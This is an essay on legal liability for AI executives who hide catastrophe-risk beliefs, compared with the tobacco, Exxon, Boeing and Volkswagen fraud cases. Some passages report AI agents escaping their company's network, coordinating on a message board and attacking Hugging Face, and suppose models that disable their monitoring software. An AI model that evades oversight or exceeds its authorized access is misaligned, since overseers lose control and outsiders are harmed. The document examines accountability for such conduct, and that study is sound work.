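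Florida's case against OpenAI centers on catastrophic risk. *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the state calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares, such as public health, and a state can ask a court to stop one before the worst happens. Florida is therefore trying to get around the rule that an injury must come first. It would also avoid the problem of a defendant who can't pay, because it is asking for an order rather than money.

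Florida relies heavily on the industry's own warnings. It cites Paul Christiano's statement, on joining OpenAI's board, that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon, and a letter in which 1,300 AI industry employees supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. The state wrote of the defendants, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This overstates their position, because an executive can, without contradiction, support a slowdown that binds every developer and oppose one that binds only their own company. OpenAI's spokesperson made roughly this point to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, saying that the company wanted policies for the entire industry.

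To get a temporary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and that money could not repair the threatened harm. Extinction clearly meets the second requirement, but success on the merits is more doubtful. The state pointed to reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Walker and Lotz noted that most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI had also just announced a pause in training its most capable models, which gave the judge less reason to act quickly.

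The rulings so far have been about which court should hear the case. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Cannon. Florida had tried to prevent this by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI or Altman had a duty to warn anyone. The latest entry in a timeline of the case, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), is the injunction request.

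### More liability or less

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should deter catastrophes by using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the larger disasters they risked. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, a loss no court could collect, and a 5% chance of first causing an accident the developer could pay for. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the court adds $2 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected penalty of 5% × $2 billion, or $100 million, and has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

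The main weakness of this plan is that it works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, because nobody could collect damages afterward. It also requires a court to estimate the probability of the larger disaster, which experts disagree about. And it is hard to reconcile with existing law. Weil would allow punitive damages even where no human acted with malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards ten or more times the compensatory damages will seldom be constitutional. If the accident did $20 million of damage, a $2 billion penalty would be a hundred times the compensatory damages.

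Weil also favors strict liability for advanced AI, under which a developer would pay for the harm its systems cause even if it had been careful. A 2026 model bill, written for legislatures to adopt, would establish this rule. Plaintiffs would not have to prove what the executive knew, and a developer could not escape liability by pointing to its warnings. The rule would not require executives to disclose their beliefs, but it would weaken one reason for hiding them, because liability would no longer depend on evidence of fault, such as an email about the risk. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers question customers before selling a policy and can often cancel it if the customer lied about something material. The example executive might then have to tell an underwriter what they had never told the public.

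Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, would instead limit developers' tort liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. The argument for this is that lawsuits make policy slowly and unpredictably. Juries in fifty states would decide after the fact what a careful developer should have done, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to foresee them all. Fear of those verdicts might lead companies to block valuable uses or to say as little as possible about danger.

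Ball is right that tort law is a poor way to set technical standards, and a certifier could examine a model before release, which no jury can. Under his proposal, developers could still be sued if a model did harm without any customer misusing it. But certification justifies the protection he proposes only if the standards are strict enough, and a certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep them lenient. Many of Florida's examples involve customers doing dangerous things with ChatGPT's help, so a certified developer might have been immune from much of the case.

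Immunity would also deprive the public of a source of information. Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents and force executives to answer questions under oath, even when no law required them to publish anything. Florida's complaint draws on the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and on a diary that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had to read aloud to a jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. If the head of a frontier developer has written down a private estimate of the risk of catastrophe that differs from their public one, a lawsuit over a smaller injury is one of the likelier ways it would be revealed.

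## Fraud by public denial: the tobacco and Exxon cases

If a lawsuit exposed a private estimate that contradicted an executive's public denials, the accusers would probably call the denials fraud. American courts have already ruled that the major cigarette companies lied for decades about what they knew, and cities and states are still trying to prove something similar about ExxonMobil and other oil companies.

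### What makes a denial fraudulent

In an ordinary civil suit for fraud, the plaintiff has to prove that:

1. the defendant made a false statement about a material fact;
2. the defendant knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, a guilty state of mind that lawyers call scienter;
3. the defendant meant the plaintiff to act on it;
4. the plaintiff reasonably did act on it;
5. the plaintiff lost something as a result.

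A fraud claim based on silence normally fails at the first step, because someone who says nothing has made no statement. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the parties have a relationship of trust. But a plaintiff suing over a denial doesn't need to prove a duty to speak, because the defendant chose to speak and so had a duty not to lie. The example executive is therefore fairly safe from a fraud claim as long as they never mention catastrophe, but much less safe once they say there is "no realistic prospect" of one.

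Executives who defend such a statement as an opinion have still misstated a fact about themselves if they didn't hold that opinion, because people who give an opinion imply that they hold it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a case about company directors who had misstated what they planned to do with investors' money, an English judge wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

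The federal mail and wire fraud statutes are broader in that the government need not prove that anyone believed the lie or lost money. It must prove a scheme to cheat people out of money or property by material deception, and the use of the mail or electronic communications to carry it out. The statutes could apply if the example executive denied the danger in order to sell subscriptions, but probably not if the only purpose was to calm voters or avoid regulation.

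### What the tobacco companies knew

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public fears about cancer. On January 4, 1954, the industry ran a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which treated the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open question. The companies kept to that position for more than forty years. They also promised to fund independent research. Bergman and Zill report in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* that company documents described the resulting research council as a "public relations front", and that lawyers guided its grants.

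*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appellate ruling in the federal government's case against the tobacco industry, sets out much of the evidence from the companies' own files.

| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "well established" | 28 years later, Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
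| Addiction | In 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company sold "an addictive drug" | In 1994, a trade group official compared smokers to "chocoholics" |
| Light cigarettes | A 1978 British American Tobacco memo acknowledged that most habitual smokers inhale more to make up for weaker cigarettes | The companies marketed light brands as less harmful |
| Secondhand smoke | In 1980, a Philip Morris scientist found "little to criticize" in a paper on damage to nonsmokers' airways | The trade group published a booklet denying that anyone had shown a hazard |

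The head of public relations at the tobacco industry's trade group warned the group's president that a court might find they were "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

### Seven chief executives under oath

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a congressional subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. According to the transcript in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), six said they believed it was not. The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because they don't intoxicate anyone, and Wyden counted this as the same answer.

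The Justice Department considered charging the executives with perjury. Bergman and Zill report that the department gave up because it is difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief". The 1963 memo showed what a Brown & Williamson lawyer had thought, not what the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, thought 31 years later. Jeffrey Wigand, a research executive whom the company had fired, testified that Sandefur had lied to Congress. But a prosecutor would have had to prove Sandefur's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt, and a defense lawyer would have pointed out that Wigand had a grievance.

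The word "addictive" was also ambiguous. In the hearing transcript in PBS Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, William Campbell of Philip Morris argued that smoking could not be an addiction because more than 40 million Americans had quit, most of them without help. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner should ask a more precise question. That rule would have made James Johnston's answer about classic definitions especially hard to prosecute.

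Prosecutors turned to other possible crimes, including conspiracy to defraud and false statements to the government. A biotechnology company that had helped develop high-nicotine tobacco pleaded guilty to a minor charge. But when the Justice Department filed a civil suit against the industry in September 1999, it announced that it had no pending criminal investigations of the industry.

The industry's public position had changed by January 1998, when the leading companies' chief executives testified again. None of the seven earlier witnesses still held the same job. Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026) reports that several of the 1998 witnesses acknowledged under oath that nicotine was addictive and smoking harmed health.

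### How the courts found intent

The government brought its civil suit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. RICO forbids running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes, which can include mail and wire fraud. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive smokers. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in 2009. RICO applies to individuals as well as companies, but the government sued only nine manufacturers and two trade organizations. The judgment therefore held no executive personally liable, although its orders also bound the companies' officers.

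A company has no mind of its own, so the judges had to decide whose intent counted. The D.C. Circuit looked at the officers and employees who had made, ordered or approved each statement. It doubted that a court could create a guilty "collective intent" by adding one employee's knowledge to another's innocent remark. But it allowed a judge to infer that an executive meant to deceive when:

- the company's research repeatedly pointed to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive;
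- internal memos accepted that conclusion, even if nobody could show that the executive had received them;
- the executive then publicly said the opposite.

Sometimes the evidence was more direct. Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's president, denied on television in 1971 that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. Where the evidence was circumstantial, the court held that such widespread knowledge inside the companies showed at least reckless disregard for the truth, and that recklessness was enough for fraud.

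R.J. Reynolds argued in its petition to the Supreme Court (RJR, 2010) that the statements were opinions in a scientific dispute and that nobody had shown that any individual said something they believed to be false. The Court declined to hear the case. The argument has some force against using memos to infer what executives believed, since that could implicate an executive who never read the research. It is less convincing for these companies, because their executives had planned products around the findings. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that executives there discussed how to respond to the evidence on disease, not whether it was valid.

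The court rejected two other defenses for reasons that matter for AI. The companies argued that scientists had reached no consensus on secondhand smoke before a 1986 report by the Surgeon General. The court held that the test was whether the companies knew their statements were false, not whether anyone else did. The companies also argued that their denials could not have been material, because the public already knew smoking was dangerous and would not have believed the denials. The court replied that a statement is material if a reasonable buyer would think the subject important, even if the buyer would not believe the statement.

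### Free speech and corrective statements

The First Amendment did not help the companies, because it does not protect fraud. They also relied on a doctrine that protects attempts to persuade the government to act, but the D.C. Circuit held that the doctrine does not cover deliberate falsehoods. The court added that the companies would have had a better argument if they had sincerely believed their false statements.

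Testimony to Congress may still have more protection than advertising. Kessler excluded six alleged acts of fraud because they were congressional testimony, and the appeals court did not decide whether she was right. If the example executive denied the danger both in an advertisement and at a Senate hearing, the advertisement might be easier to use in a fraud case. Lying to Congress can, however, be a separate crime.

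RICO allowed Kessler to prevent future fraud but not to make the companies repay their past profits. She ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and secondhand smoke. She reasoned that a company would find it harder to keep lying if it also had to publish the truth. The D.C. Circuit agreed, provided the statements contained only "purely factual and uncontroversial information". It sent back her order for displays in shops because the retailers had not had a hearing. According to Daily Monitor's *Case against the tobacco industry*, the court set the wording in 2012. After further appeals, the newspaper and television notices began in November 2017, more than 11 years after the original judgment.

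Kessler refused to make the companies publish all the "health and safety risk information" in their files, though she ordered them to give the public access to documents disclosed in litigation. One of the largest fraud judgments in American history thus required the companies to correct particular lies but imposed no general duty to tell the public everything they knew.

### How accurate Exxon's forecasts were

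Cigarettes were already killing people when tobacco companies denied it, but Exxon's scientists were making predictions, as people who worry about AI are. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, January 2023) tested how accurate those predictions were.

They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperatures. Exxon's scientists produced 12 projections with models they built or ran, usually with outside researchers, and took the other four from other people's work.

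The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed. Because a forecast can fail just by assuming the wrong amount of carbon dioxide, they also measured warming relative to the change in the heating effect of human emissions. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, the results were 10 of 12 and 9 of 12, respectively. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these different ways of counting.

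They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that temperatures would not change:

skill = 1 − (projection's error ÷ no-change forecast's error)

If the no-change forecast missed by 0.6°C and the projection by 0.2°C, the skill score would be 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67%, which is also the average for all 16 projections. The projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72% on the comparison over time. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

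Exxon's leaders spoke very differently. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the results "the nail-in-the-coffin" of Exxon's claim that it had been falsely accused. Supran and Oreskes had also given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The results are somewhat weaker as evidence of fraud, because fraud depends on what the speaker believed at the time, and nobody in 1982 could know that a projection from that year would later score 82%. Exxon had also not hidden all of its research, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. But publishing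 accurate forecasts in journals doesn't excuse telling the public that nobody can make them. By 2000, Raymond could also check the early projections against two decades of warming.

The University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* reports a reply made on Exxon's behalf, that the company's understanding of climate science developed along with the wider scientific community's. This is probably true, since Exxon's projections matched those of independent scientists, but it doesn't explain why the company's public statements expressed so much more doubt than its own scientists or independent ones did.

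### Exxon in court

New York's attorney general sued Exxon in 2018 and lost at trial in December 2019. Exxon had told investors that it allowed for future climate rules by assuming a cost for carbon emissions, and the state alleged that the company secretly used lower figures to assess its own projects. Justice Barry Ostrager accepted that Exxon used one figure to forecast world energy demand and another to estimate the costs of particular projects. He found that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state lost even though its main claim, under the Martin Act, required no proof of intent. It had dropped its other fraud claims at the end of the trial. Ostrager called it "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so his ruling doesn't settle whether Exxon lied about global warming.

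Massachusetts sued in 2019, and its case is much closer to the tobacco litigation. The state alleges that Exxon deceived consumers as well as investors, and that its public campaigns misrepresented what its scientists had long known. The state's consumer-protection law does not require the attorney general to prove that Exxon meant to deceive anyone. Exxon argued that the suit punished it for petitioning the government, but in 2022 the state's highest court refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

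Many of the other climate suits depend on *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which the US Supreme Court heard on October 5, 2026. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the claims include nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy. Boulder County also accuses the companies of concealing the dangers of their products. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that Boulder was seeking compensation, not trying to regulate emissions.

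The companies argue that federal law leaves no room for such state claims, because emissions cross state and national borders. ExxonMobil told Fortune (2026) that "fragmented state-court actions" were the wrong way to set climate policy, and the Trump administration has supported the companies. Eight of the nine justices took part in the argument, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some of them seemed skeptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments. The justices must also decide whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case yet. If they find that they do not, the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the suits, expects the other cases to continue. The law firm Jenner & Block predicted a decision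 by mid-2027.

Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could determine the outcome of more than two dozen similar suits. Even if the companies win, a case like Massachusetts's might still be able to proceed. The question before the Court concerns claims for injuries from greenhouse gases, and a state that penalizes false advertising doesn't need to show that anyone's emissions caused harm such as flooding.

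### Whether AI companies resemble them

The tobacco and Exxon cases differ most from the example executive's in their evidence. Tobacco companies denied a danger that their scientists had measured repeatedly in people who were already ill. Exxon's projections were forecasts, but they came from physical models that other scientists could check, and they could be tested against new data each year. The executive's 15% estimate has no comparable measurements or models behind it, so an accuser could challenge only whether a denial was sincere.

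AI companies have also behaved differently in public from the cigarette makers, who jointly told smokers in 1954 that nobody had proved the danger. Several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The tobacco case suggests that such candor can count in a company's favor. One manufacturer, Liggett, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and it cooperated with the government. Kessler found that Liggett had left the conspiracy and imposed no order on it.

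Customers can also do less to protect themselves from AI than from cigarettes. A smoker who believed the denials ran a higher risk of cancer than one who quit, whereas cancelling a chatbot subscription barely changes the customer's risk from human extinction. A court might still find the danger material, because some customers would not want to fund it, but the argument is weaker than it was for cigarettes.

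In other respects, the comparison is unfavorable to AI companies. Disagreement among experts would not protect an executive who privately agreed with the pessimists, just as the lack of consensus on secondhand smoke did not protect the cigarette makers. Developers also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders can't, much as Philip Morris knew more than government scientists about how people smoked light cigarettes. And a chief executive who publicly warns that superintelligence could cause extinction can still commit fraud by knowingly telling a hospital that a model passed a test it failed.

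Fraud law would apply equally to insincere warnings. An executive who privately thought the risk was negligible but warned investors of catastrophe to raise the share price would also be misstating a belief for money.

An AI case would closely resemble the tobacco cases if the lie concerned a measured hazard. Suppose a developer's testers find that its models disable their monitoring software in a fifth of long tasks, and that the next two models do the same. In internal memos, staff treat the finding as established, and the chief executive approves a budget to protect the company's own network from the problem. The chief executive then tells banks and hospitals that the models have never resisted human control, and they buy the product. A prosecutor would have the research, the memos, the contradictory statement and the customers' payments as evidence, and would not have to prove any probability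 of catastrophe. If several developers had also agreed to make the same denial and had paid a supposedly independent institute to support it, the case would begin to resemble the tobacco companies' racketeering conspiracy as well.

The half-truth about passed safety tests could also be fraudulent, because the D.C. Circuit held that even a partly true statement can be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. A company that advertised the tests it passed while hiding the monitoring failures would face a strong fraud claim. The claim would be much weaker if the company had reported every result accurately and its chief executive had merely kept quiet about a private risk estimate of 15%.

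The 1994 hearing is the closest precedent for the 15% figure itself. If a senator asked the example executive, "Do you believe AI could cause a catastrophe?", and the executive said no, an email giving the 15% figure would be better evidence of a lie than the 1963 memo was against Sandefur, because the executive would have written the email personally. The executive could still claim to have changed their mind, or argue about what counts as a catastrophe. A better question would be, "Have you ever told anyone that the chance was above 10%?" A false answer would be much easier to prosecute because the question is about an event rather than a belief.

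## Concealment from regulators: Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing and Volkswagen needed government approval to sell their products, and employees at both companies hid material facts from the officials who granted it. An ordinary fraud suit requires that somebody relied on the lie, but lying to the federal government can be a crime even if nobody was fooled. A denial to an official is therefore legally riskier for the example executive than the same denial on television.

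### The duty of truth to officials

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government faces up to five years in prison. The speaker need not be under oath. The statement is material if it could influence an official decision, whether or not it did. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that even simply answering "no" falsely to investigators violates the statute.

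The same section prohibits hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally apply this only to people who had a legal duty to reveal the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit overturned a federal official's convictions for concealment because no law had clearly required him to volunteer the information. Regulated companies often have such a duty, because application forms and permits specify what they must report.

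Prosecutors can also charge two or more people with conspiring to defraud the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1924 that this includes obstructing a lawful government function by deceit, so the government need not have lost any money. The charge suits cases in which several employees worked together to mislead an agency, even if none of their statements was plainly false.

A third statute forbids corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding or a congressional inquiry. Congress has defined "corruptly" to include making misleading statements and withholding information for an improper purpose. A literally true but misleading answer might therefore be obstruction even though it would not be perjury under *Bronston*.

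These laws apply more easily to half-truths and concealment than to public silence because an official, unlike a television audience, has usually asked for particular information and is about to use it to make a decision. An executive who keeps quiet about a 15% estimate breaks none of these laws if no agency has asked about it.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted further forward, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns that airline pilots would hardly ever make. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds, such as those just after takeoff, and let it move the stabilizer about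 four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted to avoid compulsory simulator sessions, which would have made the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt. Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, had told the group that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. In November 2016 he saw it operate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the group. Two months later he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, and the FAA did so. Pilots' manuals then did not explain the system.

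A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both planes. Like Challenger's crew, the passengers had no say in the risk, and before the first crash, neither did the pilots.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group but agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the terms of a three-year agreement. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the expansion of MCAS, but nobody had told the officials who set the training requirements.

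In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the people killed in the crashes were legally victims of Boeing's crime, because honest disclosure would have led to training that prepared the pilots for what happened. The effect of withholding a fact from one agency with the power to act is much easier to trace than the effect of withholding a warning from the whole public.

The case then went through several more turns:

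- In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, two days before the agreement was due to expire. Prosecutors decided in May that Boeing had broken its terms.
- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor.
- In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families.
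- In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the necessary accountability, but concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse. Some families asked an appeals court to reverse him.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed the company's diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

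Outsiders found the problem while testing cars they expected to be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. In 2013 road tests with measuring equipment on board, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it.

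Volkswagen told federal and Californian regulators that the high emissions had a technical cause, and it recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. US rules had required Volkswagen to list in its certification applications any device that weakened the emission controls, so the company had a duty to disclose as well as a duty not to lie.

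In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Including buybacks, repairs and lawsuits, the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

### Who paid personally

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Forkner | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX | A Texas jury acquitted him in 2022 |
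| Dennis Muilenburg | Boeing's chief executive | $1 million civil penalty in 2022 |
| James Liang | Volkswagen engineer | 40 months in a US prison |
| Oliver Schmidt | Volkswagen manager who dealt with US regulators | Seven years in a US prison |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | Suspended sentence of 21 months and a €1.1 million payment in Germany in 2023 |
| Four former Volkswagen managers and engineers | Included the head of diesel development | German convictions in May 2025: prison terms of four and a half years and two years seven months, and two suspended sentences |
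| Martin Winterkorn | Volkswagen's chief executive | US charges in 2018 but no trial there; his German trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health |

Forkner's acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove deceit, even when the defendant has written about lying to regulators. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding airlines, not with making false statements to the FAA. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes. The word "unknowingly" in his message supported that defense, and the jury took less than two hours to decide. Volkswagen's engineers had a weaker excuse, because software that recognizes a government test has to be written deliberately. Liang also pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors.

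Muilenburg's penalty came from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and concerned what he told investors. After the first crash, he approved a press release saying that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It did not mention that an internal review had found a safety problem with MCAS or that Boeing was redesigning the software. The commission accused him of negligence, and he settled without admitting or denying its findings. He had left Boeing with about $62 million in pay and benefits, roughly 62 times the penalty. (Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors.)

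Stadler comes closest to being a chief executive punished for silence. He admitted letting Audi keep selling cars after he had reason to suspect that their engines had been rigged, without making sure that dealers knew. The Munich court treated this failure to act as fraud. But he controlled the sales, and the suspected defect was in the cars themselves, so his case would support a duty to disclose a faulty AI model more than a duty to disclose fears about AI models in general.

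### Liability without proof of intent

One American legal doctrine makes it easier to convict a company's top executives. John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses and, after a warning, in another. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and he had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to break the law.

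Courts have since used the doctrine to impose heavier penalties. Purdue Frederick, which made the opioid OxyContin, admitted misleading people about how addictive the drug was. Three of its executives then pleaded guilty in 2007 to misdemeanors based on their positions, and together they paid $34.5 million. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella.

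The doctrine applies only to offenses that don't require intent, which legislatures have created mainly for products such as food and drugs. Section 1001 requires a knowing and willful lie, so Muilenburg could not have been convicted of deceiving the FAA merely because he ran Boeing. An officer can also argue that preventing the violation was impossible. Liability depends on a violation having occurred, so an officer's worry about one is not itself an offense.

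A legislature could extend the approach to AI by making it a minor crime for a developer not to report a serious incident, and by holding its chief executive responsible for failures they had the power to prevent. This would discourage executives from avoiding bad news, but it would be hard to decide fairly what they could have prevented. For example, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Sam Altman how OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had posted nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks. A chief executive might say that nobody could read so much output, and a prosecutor would answer that the company could have built better monitoring before running so many agents. The law would not require the example executive to reveal a 15% estimate, because it would cover only incidents, not beliefs.

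### Test results and private probabilities

If a federal agency required developers to report every escape from a test environment, and a company falsely reported none, a prosecutor could compare the form with the company's logs. The prosecutor could then look for evidence that the person who signed the form had seen the logs.

A prosecutor would find the 15% estimate much harder to use. If the executive told an official that the danger was "very low", an old email giving the figure would leave the lie as open to dispute as it would be in testimony to Congress. A jury acquitted Forkner in a dispute about what a piece of software did, and a defense lawyer would have more room to argue about how confident an executive felt.

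An agency would therefore do better to ask which tests a model failed, who asked for a delay and what the safety team recommended. The duty to answer truthfully also applies when a company approaches the government voluntarily. If a developer showed the White House a new model before release and gave officials a false test result, section 1001 could apply. If the developer only left out a bad result, prosecutors would have to show that it had a duty to disclose the result or that the omission was part of a scheme to deceive.

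### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

Members of Congress tried to get this kind of information after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 questions and asked him to publish the logs.

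They asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, whether models had disabled monitoring, and how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits. They also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body. In their 23 questions, they never asked Altman how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. It referred the members to its own account, technical reports from other companies, and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. Casar (2026) answered on September 2 that these sources revealed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. But he called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, counted its models' earlier unauthorized connections to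 the internet, or named any agency it had shared information with. The outside investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had first breached the company's internet boundary on May 26.

Anthropic had received similar questions about its own incidents. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, reports that Anthropic also gave a partial reply that did not fully answer most of the questions. Casar gave both companies until September 15 to respond fully.

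A more serious omission emerged later. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats pointed out in a letter of October 29 that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings. One of the 23 questions had asked directly about warnings. OpenAI might argue that the employees complained about monitoring in general and did not predict "such an incident", and the letter does not establish that anyone left the warnings out deliberately.

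Even a deliberate omission might not have been a crime. Section 1001 covers congressional investigations only when conducted under the authority of a committee or another official body of Congress, and the obstruction statute likewise protects only inquiries by a chamber or its committees. Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members, so Altman could have ignored them without breaking the law.

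### Getting chief executives under oath

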